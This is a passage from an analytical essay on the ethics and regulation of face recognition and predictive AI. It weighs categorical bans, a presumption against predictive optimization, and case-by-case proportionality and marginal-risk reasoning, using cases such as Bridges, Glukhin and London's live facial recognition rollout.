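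Hartzog states the second premise in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, calling the technology so toxic that regulation cannot adequately protect people from it. Selinger and Hartzog's 2020 paper gives the details for the United States, where the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches has historically not covered what people show in public. Police could therefore check anyone's photograph against a database without a judge's permission or any reason for suspicion. They could also search driver's licence photographs, which nobody had provided for that purpose. The company Clearview AI had copied three billion faces from the internet without asking.

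Barabas describes how a tool advertised for a kind purpose can end up serving another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, LEO Technologies offered American prisons software that transcribed prisoners' phone calls and searched them for keywords, supposedly to catch "cries for help" from the sick. The company then announced that a search for "coughing" had exposed a prisoner who said inmates would cough on guards. Its chief executive said the company could not control what prisons did with the information. Prisoners have unusually little power to object, so we cannot conclude from this case that no institution could do better.

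Stark's comparison with plutonium combines this argument with the one from degrading treatment. Plutonium has a few valuable uses, such as powering space probes, and governments control it tightly because its spread would be so harmful. Stark likens police face recognition to demolishing an office building with a tactical nuclear weapon, and logging in with one's face to heating a home with plutonium. But he also says that face recognition is toxic "simply by being designed and built", whatever its makers intend. Someone could accept either this claim or the case for strict control without accepting the other. The comparison is also weak in practice because software is much easier to copy than plutonium is to make, so misuse is harder to prevent and a ban is harder to enforce.

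### Three hard cases

The arguments lead to different conclusions about a tool that picks out members of a minority, a tool that infers sexual orientation from photographs, and the use of face identification to find a missing child.

| | Purpose | Degrading treatment | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting members of a minority | Wrong if made for persecutors | Wrong when used to sort individuals | Wrong wherever persecutors could get it |
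| Inferring sexual orientation | Depends on why someone builds it | Wrong without the person's consent | Wrong if nobody can keep it from persecutors |
| Finding a missing child | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless measuring faces is itself wrong | Wrong only if the system will spread to other uses |

By all three arguments, it is wrong to build a minority detector for a persecuting government. A general ethnicity classifier is a harder case because auditors could use it too. For *Gender Shades*, a dermatologist sorted photographs by skin type, and software that did the same for millions of photographs could help researchers find bias in other systems. By the argument from purpose, selling the classifier to the police would be wrong, but the classifier itself would not be. Stark would still object that it assigns people a race by their looks, although an auditor who only counts errors makes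 no decision about anyone. The most serious objection is that the police could obtain a copy of the auditor's classifier, and a government that persecutes a minority will not outlaw this.

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, by the Stanford researchers Kosinski and Wang, describes a program trained on more than 35,000 photographs from a public database of people who had said whether they were gay or straight. Given pairs of one gay and one straight person, the program correctly identified which was which for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Human judges did little better than guessing.

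The researchers explain the 91% figure with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. If the program picks the 100 men it rates most likely to be gay, 47 of them are, compared with seven in a random 100. That is a hit rate of 67% (47 of the 70 gay men) and a false positive rate of just under 6% (53 of the other 930). If it picks only ten men, nine are gay.

Critics disputed what the program had learned. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* points out that some differences between the average gay and straight faces in the study were superficial, such as the eyeshadow that the average straight woman appeared to wear. Kosinski and Wang mention make-up and baseball caps, but they believe that facial structure differs too. They studied only white Americans and left out bisexual people, though they report that two later studies replicated the result. Stark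 and Hutson treat the finding as debunked. The dispute matters less to the moral question than either side suggests, because police who arrest a man for being gay harm him whether the program identified him by his grooming or by his facial structure.

The argument from purpose gives no reason to condemn the study, because Kosinski and Wang say they wanted to warn people about existing technology and used only standard tools so as not to help anyone invade others' privacy. It would give a reason to condemn the same program if they had sold it to a government that punishes homosexuality. The argument from degrading treatment applies even in a tolerant country, because the software takes away people's choice of whom to tell about their sexuality and when. The wrong is the exposure itself, so greater accuracy makes it worse.

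Kosinski and Wang are as pessimistic as Hartzog about weak institutions. They doubt that hackers, foreign intelligence services or start-ups with little to lose will obey privacy laws. But they conclude that gay people's safety will have to rest on tolerance and human rights, because privacy will fail. This may be right in the long run, but it offers little to a gay man in a country that executes people for having sex with men. Kosinski and Wang also say that the numbers ordinary face recognition software computes already contain information about sexual orientation, which makes it harder to rule out predicting orientation while keeping face recognition.

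Finding a missing child is plainly a good purpose. The software compares her photograph with the faces of people in a station, much as a parent might, without ranking her or inferring anything about her character. The other people scanned may resent it, but being scanned doesn't mark them as inferior. The search is degrading only if Stark is right to object to measuring faces at all, and few parents would find that objection persuasive.

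The argument therefore depends on what happens to the system afterwards. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses are dangerous because they accustom people to the technology. "Obscurity" here means the protection people ordinarily have because strangers who see them don't know their names. Stark makes the same complaint about cartoon avatars that copy their users' expressions, calling them "facial privacy loss leaders". On this argument, the most sympathetic use may be the riskiest, because politicians find it hardest to refuse and a later government would only have to load a different list of people to repurpose the system.

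### Objections and replies

Critics of the categorical view call the line between forbidden and permitted capabilities arbitrary, and Stark and Hutson's definition gives them an example. It covers inferences about "body composition" from physical characteristics, which includes a watch that estimates its wearer's body fat. Stark and Hutson accept that they have grouped benign technologies with harmful ones, and reply that many familiar technologies also rest on physiognomic ideas. Their footnotes offer a better reply, a list of American laws against phrenology. Azusa in California, for example, banned practising it for money, and its officials evidently didn't need to know exactly where phrenology ends. Narrow definitions can also leave too much out. When Washington State debated face recognition in 2019, a bill backed by industry covered only software that identifies people, while a rival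 bill supported by civil liberties groups also covered software that judges a person's state of mind or "level of dangerousness". Still, a vague boundary is a much bigger problem in a law that punishes developers than in an essay.

Fingerprinting is another difficulty for this view, because police have long used it and few people want to ban it. Selinger and Hartzog answer that faces are different. A camera can capture many faces at once from far away without anyone noticing, and covering your face attracts more suspicion than wearing gloves. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Software can also try to read emotion or demographic traits from a face, while a fingerprint only establishes who someone is. These differences are good reasons to expect more abuse of face recognition, so they support the argument from weak institutions,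 but they don't support Stark's objection to putting numbers on bodies, which seems to apply to fingerprinting as well.

Opponents also say that the argument from weak institutions is an empirical forecast, not a moral principle. They are right, and its defenders should admit it. In their 2018 essay, Hartzog and Selinger tied categorical bans to cases where the harms far outweigh the benefits. Many sensible prohibitions, including those on plutonium, rest on forecasts. But forecasts have to be checked against evidence, and the evidence in their 2020 paper is mixed. By August 2020, 13 American cities and towns had banned their own agencies from using face recognition. IBM had left the business and Amazon had paused sales of the technology to police for a year, but Clearview carried on. Reformers may ask why a legislature that can enforce a ban couldn't enforce a strict licence. The best answer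 is that a ban is easier to enforce, because any search would break it, whereas under a licence someone has to check the reason for every search.

The bill that Selinger and Hartzog supported in 2020 was milder than their thesis. It would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition and withheld some funding from states and cities that did not do the same. Because it would have restricted the police but left engineers free to build the software, many reformers could have voted for it.

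The hardest objection to answer comes from people the technology would help. Stark adopts a rule suggested by the researcher Sebastian Benthall, that nobody should build a machine learning system for a decision if a better method without machine learning already exists. This rules out logging in by face, since passwords work, but not searching for a missing child when the police have tried everything else. Someone who wants a ban for fear of future repression has to accept that some children the software could have found will stay missing, and has to show that the repression is likely enough to justify this.

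Stark makes one exception, suggesting that regulators could approve face recognition as an aid for people with impaired vision, under controls like those on medical devices. Stark and Hutson, who class face recognition as physiognomic AI, later dismissed all assistive uses of such technology. The earlier position is more humane, but it is not a case against building face recognition, because someone has to build it before a blind person can use it.

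## The view that developers must first justify building

Stark's exception for blind users resembles the way most countries treat medicines, which companies may not sell until regulators have seen evidence that they work. Some researchers would extend this rule to whole classes of AI system and presume each one illegitimate until its makers show otherwise. This is milder than a ban, because a developer with good enough evidence may go ahead, but stricter than ordinary practice, in which a company releases a system and critics then have to prove that it does harm. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a system works, because ordinary practice lets the company sell it anyway and the presumption does not.

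Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for this rule in detail in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Two of the four authors, Barocas and Narayanan, also co-wrote the textbook that puts legitimacy before fairness. The paper applies the presumption only to predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. A college practises it if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. A college that admits everyone above a fixed test score does not, because a person wrote that rule. A college whose software imitates its admissions officers' past choices doesn't either, because the software forecasts nothing. Software that forecasts which streets will see crime is also excluded, since it makes no decisions about individuals.

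The researchers read 387 news reports, academic papers, competition descriptions and other documents, and found 47 possible applications. From these they chose eight that were in use, were reasonably well documented and had serious consequences for the people concerned.

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years or a missed court date | Release or bail |
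| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Risk of dropping out | Varies, e.g. enrolment next autumn | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
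| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone judged the user to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

Developers of such systems commonly promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems do not fulfill these promises, and that a system must at least fulfill them to be legitimate, since the public accepted it on that basis.

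### Seven flaws

A correct prediction is not enough to decide what to do. A college may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is moving to another city, extra advice won't keep her. Acting on a prediction can also help make it true, since higher bail can make defendants more likely to reoffend. Before their bail study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because everyone knows what an umbrella does, and carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues came across no real application where a forecast was enough in this way. Even with missed court dates, which courts treat as a risk to predict, reminding defendants of their appointments helps them show up.

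The outcome a model predicts may also differ from the one that matters. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their records show only arrests, and heavier policing leads to more arrests of Black people.

Models often do worse on people who differ from those in the training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to jail too many people. Past decisions also distort the data. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to need readmission, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that followed the model might have stopped sending them there.

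Some outcomes are hard to predict with any method. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed that it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, so that their operations could go to others. By their own figures, turning away the riskiest 10% would prevent 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so nearly four in five refusals would be based on a wrong prediction.

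Models perform unequally between groups partly because it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to equalise every kind of error when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, as Amsterdam's engineers found. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, EAB Navigate labelled Black men high-risk 3.9 times as often as white men. Wang and colleagues think the best remedy often lies outside the software, such as helping defendants get to court.

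People also need a way to contest mistakes, and a proper one is expensive. Somebody has to explain the decision, show people their data and hear appeals, which uses up the savings the vendor promised. None of the eight systems gave people an adequate way to contest mistakes. A glitch gave the wrong risk scores to some families in Allegheny County, who had no way of finding out. HireVue published an audit of its hiring software, but anyone who downloaded it had to agree not to quote it.

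The last flaw is that people game a score once it matters to them. Doctors once considered allocating kidneys by how many years each patient would gain from a transplant. This would have given patients whose kidneys failed younger a better chance, and so discouraged people from looking after their kidneys. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer is safer. Decision-makers also game measures. Mount Saint Mary's, an American college, used dropout predictions to push out struggling students early and keep its graduation rate high.

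Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system, but many of these 56 findings are weak. For Velogica, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. For Facebook's suicide predictor, part of the case for poor accuracy is that the company published no accuracy figures. That would be a fair complaint if developers already bore the burden of proof, but it is a poor reason for placing the burden on them. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance, so their findings may not hold for the other 39. A summary by two of the authors, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, claims only that the analysis "hints" at flaws throughout the category.

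Even so, the flaws come from steps that every developer of such a system must take, such as choosing a target and collecting past data. Asking about those steps each time is reasonable, and the paper provides 27 questions for doing so.

### Health costs and health needs

ImpactPro is the algorithm from Obermeyer's study, which chose patients for a programme of extra care by predicting their costs. Hospitals had no single record of need, but they did have bills, and these were lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Some invented numbers show how such a model can go wrong even if it predicts costs perfectly. Let N be a patient's need on a scale from 0 to 10, and let a be the yearly spending per point of need. The patient's cost is then C = aN. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least t, and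 the predictions are perfect, a patient gets in when:

N ≥ t ÷ a

Suppose t is $7,000, and a is $1,000 for white patients and $700 for Black patients. A white patient then qualifies with a need of 7, and a Black patient with a need of 10. A Black patient with a need of 9 therefore doesn't qualify, even if the model predicts every cost correctly.

An early evaluation of the real algorithm missed the same problem. It compared predicted costs with actual costs and found the scores reliable for both groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disparity appeared only when researchers used more direct measures of health. Hospitals collect much of their data for insurance billing, so the paper doesn't attribute the decision to use costs to naivety.

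### Systems that cannot work

Raji and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that AI systems in use often do not work, but that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it provides any benefit. In 2018, for example, the EU began using software at its border that its makers claimed could detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements. Anyone who weighed the travellers' privacy against border security was assuming that the software provided some security.

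Testing may not settle whether a product works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raises this concern about general-purpose models, warning that some failures appear only in real use.

Raji and colleagues call a task impossible when "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) calls systems that attempt such tasks "Impossible AI". A standard example is predicting criminality from a face. The Israeli company Faception claims to recognise terrorists from their photographs and describes its method as "objective like blood testing".

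No accuracy score can justify such a product, because it lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer collects photographs of convicted criminals and of other people, trains a model to tell them apart, and reports 99% accuracy on new photographs. That figure is how often the model's guesses match the conviction records, but the police want to know how often the guesses are right about who is a criminal type. If the conviction records were wrong about 30% of people, a model that reproduced them perfectly would be wrong about the same 30%.

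Nobody can estimate that percentage for criminality, because there is no such trait to check the records against. People do commit crimes, but what counts as a crime depends on the law, and who is convicted depends on the police and the courts. A new law against demonstrations could make thousands of people criminals without changing their faces. Raising the model's accuracy from 99% to 100% would make its predictions match the records more closely, but it would not help the model detect criminality.

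The developer could instead claim only to predict convictions. That claim might be testable, but the police would then have to explain why they suspect someone for looking like people whom courts convicted in the past.

Not every mismatch is this bad. ImpactPro can be fixed because hospitals could, with more effort, measure health needs directly. Bail tools at least concern real crimes, but they are harder to fix because many crimes are never discovered.

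"Impossible" is also too strong for some of the systems on Sharma's list, such as those that infer sexual orientation from faces. People can say whether they are gay, so a developer can check a system's guesses against their answers, and the Stanford program's guesses were far better than chance. Sharma accepts that these classifications are contentious, and that many people see the obstacles to emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall".

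Sharma also warns critics against believing the vendors' advertising. The American senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion recognition would help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma replies that such fears make the product sound better than it is, and might lead legislators to ban it at protests while employers go on using it. This is a good point about emotion recognition, but underestimating a system that works may be worse for people a government is hunting, because they will take fewer precautions if they believe they can't be detected.

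The EU has since banned some of these systems one by one, including emotion recognition at work and in education, which its AI Act prohibits with exemptions for criminal investigations. A presumption against building would also cover products that legislators had not thought of.

### Whether people should face the same burden

Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, teenagers who pass start taking more risks, and those who fail cannot find out why. Wang and colleagues think this is obviously a bad idea, and that real applications seem better only because people are used to them. But people are also used to age limits, which nobody has to justify by answering 27 questions, even though an age limit is a crude prediction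 that everyone below it is too dangerous to drive.

Human judgment would often fail the same test. Liu and colleagues, who include all four writers of "Against Predictive Optimization", report a long line of research in which statistical predictions usually matched or beat those of experts. They also describe officials who ration housing vouchers by categories that mix aims, such as rewarding local ties and meeting health needs, without stating a testable goal. If agencies have to justify only the algorithm, they will sometimes keep a worse human procedure, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

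Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, but think better alternatives often exist. A college, for example, could hold a lottery among qualified applicants. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used simple categories such as age and occupation instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. People could understand the order and argue about it, and health workers were given early access partly in recognition of the danger they had faced.

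Algorithms should also face a heavier burden of justification than human decision-makers because their errors can spread further. A bad judge affects one courtroom, whereas Epic put the same weak predictor into hundreds of hospitals. Agencies should still examine the human decisions they already make.

### Measuring the effects of decisions

Developers can repair some of the flaws by measuring what their systems' decisions achieve. Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for what would happen to a person without help and Y(1) for what would happen with it. Using the facts known about the person, X, an agency can rank people in two ways:

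- By risk: E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help
- By effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference that help would make

An agency that ranks people by risk reaches the worst-off people, which may be its aim. It does the most good only if those people also gain most from its help, and they may not. An American programme sent unemployed people to compulsory training if a model predicted that they would stay on benefits for a long time. Some offices had too few places and chose at random among people with the same borderline score, so researchers could compare those who went with those who didn't. The people at moderate risk benefited most.

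Some developers could therefore meet the burden of proof. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Others would fail, since a study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect.

Wang and colleagues had anticipated such repairs, but they think each one moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization as they define it. Their claim that the flaws resist technical fixes is therefore partly true by definition. The two positions also differ little in practice, because both papers call for evidence beyond accurate predictions. Such evidence can be slow to collect. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn who repays.

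A trial also measures only the outcome its designers choose. If a government detained people whom software had flagged as likely to protest, a careful trial that counted protests might well show that the programme worked.

### A tool that works well

Evidence about the limits of prediction goes out of date. Epic's poor result dates from 2021. In a 2020 study, machine learning models with thousands of facts about each child predicted later events such as eviction about as well as simple models with a few variables. AI has improved a great deal since then. Later interviews with participants in the 2020 study showed that important influences on their lives were missing from the data. Developers could collect some of that information, which might improve prediction, but they would have to watch people more closely to get it.

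A system that predicted its target perfectly, everywhere and for everyone, would avoid the problems of shifting populations, limited accuracy and unequal error rates. But the target could still be the wrong one, people could still game it, and decisions based on its predictions could still do no good. Those affected would also still need a way to object to the target. The presumption would therefore keep some of its force. Wang and colleagues would apply it most strictly where a government decides, the consequences are severe, and people cannot go elsewhere. They worry much less about a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

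Almost none of this criticism applies to System B, from the invented demonstration. It identifies people and forecasts nothing, so it isn't predictive optimization. It also works, and the name it supplies is exactly what the police want. The 27 questions cannot be used to rule it out, because Wang and colleagues deliberately left out objections to the institutions that use these systems, which officials find easy to dismiss. Omitting those objections makes their case more persuasive to a well-meaning official, but they have few arguments to offer a competent official with bad aims.

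They do remark that "power is always presumptively objectionable and requires justification", and this principle would cover System B. The government would have to justify searching for its critics, and the system's accuracy would not count as a justification. But a developer who built the software to find missing children would have a good justification, and nobody would have to ask for another if its use later changed.

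## The view that benefits and harms should be weighed case by case

People who would weigh benefits and harms case by case don't think face identification is right or wrong in itself, so they would ask that developer for a new justification each time the use changed. They have two main methods. Human rights courts apply the proportionality test, a fixed series of questions about a government's action. AI researchers deciding whether to release a model more often estimate its marginal risk, the harm it would add to what people could already do without it. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

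### The proportionality test

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly, but governments may interfere with these rights for good enough reasons. Courts check the reasons in order:

1. Legal basis: published rules allow the interference and limit officials' discretion.
2. Legitimate aim: the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right.
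3. Suitability: the measure has a rational connection to the aim.
4. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim acceptably well.
5. Balance: the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

A measure that fails any step violates the right, however large its benefits.

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said police cameras had scanned his face on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition three months later. The leading European case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), concerned a man who demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's summary of the case,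 police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. He said they used face recognition on screenshots to identify him, then used live face recognition several days later to find and arrest him. Russia convicted him of failing to give notice of his demonstration.

The judges held that the South Wales force lacked a sufficient legal basis because its policies left too much to individual officers. The policies did not settle who could go on a watchlist, the set of faces that the cameras look for, and one category covered "persons simply of possible interest". They also did not limit where officers could put the cameras. Tomlinson (2020) reports in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* that the force also lost on its data protection impact assessment and its duty to consider equality.

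Nobody in Bridges disputed that catching wanted people is a legitimate aim. The requirement of a legitimate aim rarely stops a government, since it can describe almost any search as preventing crime, even the search for Glukhin, who had broken a Russian rule.

Suitability is also easy to show. On the shopping street, the police searched for 919 people and got ten possible matches. Two were wrong, and the eight correct ones led to two arrests. At the exhibition, the system correctly picked out one person, who had made a bomb threat there the year before, but the police arrested nobody. Both sides accepted that these results were enough to show suitability. In Moscow, if Glukhin's account is right, the technology did what the police wanted.

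Necessity should be harder for the police to prove, because they would have to show that ordinary detective work or a much shorter watchlist would not be enough. But Bridges's lawyers did not argue necessity on appeal. Russia failed this test at the European Court, which found that its interference met no "pressing social need" and added that live face recognition calls for even greater safeguards.

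The Court of Appeal sided with the police on the balance of benefits and harms, although it had already decided the case on other grounds. It agreed with the lower court that Bridges had suffered very little. The software had processed his face and discarded the data almost at once, and no officer had seen any information about him.

Better rules could repair South Wales's failure but not Russia's, because the European Court objected to pursuing a peaceful protester in this way at all. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, notes that the Court still called face recognition highly intrusive but not incompatible with human rights in itself. By the same reasoning, System B would be unlawful in the invented demonstration but might be lawful in a search for a missing child. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the body behind the Convention,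 by the time Glukhin won.

### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its rules on facial recognition cameras in 2024, and two campaigners challenged the new version in court. Shaun Thompson is a Black community worker whom the cameras had misidentified as his brother. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Silkie Carlo directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and has stayed away from protests because of the cameras. In April, Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled for the police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

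The policy allows police to use live face recognition in "hotspots" for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where they have specific intelligence about someone. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons and picks those in the top quarter of each police district for crime, so a quarter of each district will qualify however safe it becomes. The judges found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They did not decide whether the cameras were necessary or struck a fair balance, because the claimants did not ask them to. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers the legal analysis incomplete, partly for this reason. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

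The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, and BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the number of false alerts from the same report. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives a higher arrest count for 2025. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers six months of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police was much less successful.

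| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| London, 2025 (to early December) | Over 3.5 million | Not given | 1,010 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Rail trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in 2025 and says that more than 1,400 of the roughly 2,100 people arrested since the start of 2024 had been charged or cautioned. According to Holgate and Farbey, false alerts fell from one for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024 to about one in 300,000 in the following year. The police had meanwhile raised the similarity score needed for a match from 0.6 to, typically, 0.64.

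These figures do not include a hit rate, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The police call the sample very small, which is fair, but that means it can neither prove bias nor rule it out.

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a specific law, a code of practice and an independent watchdog. The law would require police to use face recognition proportionately, and only in places where officers believe wanted people "could be present". In a city the size of London, that condition would cover most busy streets. The Home Office also reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the cameras caused the fall.

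In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police cameras, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, MPs opened an inquiry into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

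### Marginal risk

Courts apply the proportionality test mostly to governments, and usually after someone has built the system. A developer deciding whether to build or release one can instead estimate its marginal risk. For each kind of harm i, let sᵢ be its severity and pᵢ its probability. Then:

Added harm = Σ [pᵢ(with the capability) − pᵢ(without it)] × sᵢ

The sign Σ means the developer adds up the results for all kinds of harm. They then compare the total with the added benefit, calculated the same way.

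In a hypothetical example, a company is considering releasing an app that identifies any stranger from a photograph. It looks at two possible harms over the next year. A stalker might use the app to trace a victim (severity 100), or the government might use it to jail protest leaders (severity 1,000). The benefit is that charities could use it to find missing people.

| | No similar app exists | A rival already sells one |
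|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stalker traces a victim | 5% without, 15% with | 14% without, 15% with |
| Chance that the government jails protest leaders | 10% without, 40% with | 39% without, 40% with |
| Added harm | 10 + 300 = 310 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Added benefit | 50 | 20 |
| Result | Don't release | Release |

The benefit is smaller in the second column because some charities already use the rival's app. A company that counted the full 50 there would be cheating by taking credit for work the rival already does.

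The app is the same in both columns, and once it is released, the protest leaders face a 40% chance of jail either way. The answer changes because of the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the app, which nobody can observe. A small mistake about it can reverse the result. If the government's chance without the app were 37% instead of 39%, the added harm would be 31, and the company should not release the app. Companies also have an obvious motive to assume that someone else will build a capability anyway.

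The two methods differ most sharply in how they treat this counterfactual. Moscow's police might have found Glukhin without face recognition, by showing his picture to station staff. If so, the software's marginal risk in his case was small. The European Court asked whether Russia had any pressing need to pursue him like this, and the existence of a slower way to do the same wrong would not have shown that it did.

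Courts also handle bad aims differently from the formula. If a government wants to punish peaceful critics, a court can reject that aim at the second or fourth step, before it weighs anything. The formula has no such step, so a police chief who thought that jailing protest leaders was good for public order could enter it as a benefit without making an arithmetic error.

The formula does have one advantage for deciding what to build. A developer using it has to account for what a later government might do with the software, while a court approving a search for a missing child does not.

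### Decisions that cannot be undone

Simply adding up benefits and harms largely leaves out timing, which matters if the developer will know more next year and can't take the capability back. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government that has copied a database of faces may keep it after the original owner deletes it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability has a 60% chance of doing good worth 100 over ten years and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 120. Everyone will know which outcome to expect by the end of the first year, but waiting until then loses a tenth of the good.

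- Build now, with no way back: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12
- Wait a year, then build only if the news is good: 0.6 × 90 = 54
- Build now, and withdraw after a year if the news is bad: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 = 55.2

The simple sum is positive, which favours building, but waiting is worth more than four times as much because it avoids the bad outcome altogether. If the developer could withdraw the capability, building now would be slightly better than waiting. The case for delay therefore depends on the developer being unable to withdraw the capability and on the developer learning something in the meantime. If the developer knew no more after a year and built anyway, the delay would lose a year of an activity with a positive expected value.

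Refusing can also have irreversible results, since a missing child who isn't found in time may die. That is a good reason to permit an urgent search, but not to keep everyone's facial data afterwards. British police immediately delete the biometric data of people who don't match the watchlist, a safeguard that the Court of Appeal considered crucial in Bridges. Deletion makes each scan nearly reversible. But the cameras and software remain, and a later government could change the deletion rule much faster than it could build the network from scratch.

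### Problems with weighing

Critics object that weighing lets governments trade rights for convenience. If face recognition gates saved a million commuters ten seconds each, the total saving would be about 116 days. If only time counted, that would outweigh jailing an innocent person for 100 days. The European Convention on Human Rights also leaves some room for such trades, because Article 8 lists "the economic well-being of the country" among the permitted reasons for interfering with private life.

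Defenders of the proportionality test reply that its steps exist to prevent such trades. A court would ask whether the gates could work without jailing anyone, and the Convention forbids some things, such as torture, whatever the reason. This is a good reply for the courts, but the marginal risk formula has no such limit. Someone who uses it has to add one, or rate imprisonment as so severe that no amount of saved time can outweigh it.

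A second complaint is that weighing undercounts small harms to very many people. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should consider everyone whom the cameras had scanned, and the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. The judges refused, holding that a negligible impact does not gain weight because others suffer it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." But the police report their benefits as a total, such as 2,100 arrests, so critics may fairly ask them to total the intrusions as well.

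Defenders reply that a negligible harm remains negligible however many people it affects, and that critics who object to adding up commuters' seconds shouldn't add up milliseconds of face scanning. This reply is partly right, but the more serious harm is that some people, like Carlo, stay away from protests, and each of them loses something substantial. The law also leaves more room for counting the people affected than the remark about multiplication suggests. The same judges said that a court could properly consider everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy instead of two particular days. Thompson and Carlo did challenge a general policy, but they didn't raise the question of balance. The police's own policy says that a deployment is less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people.

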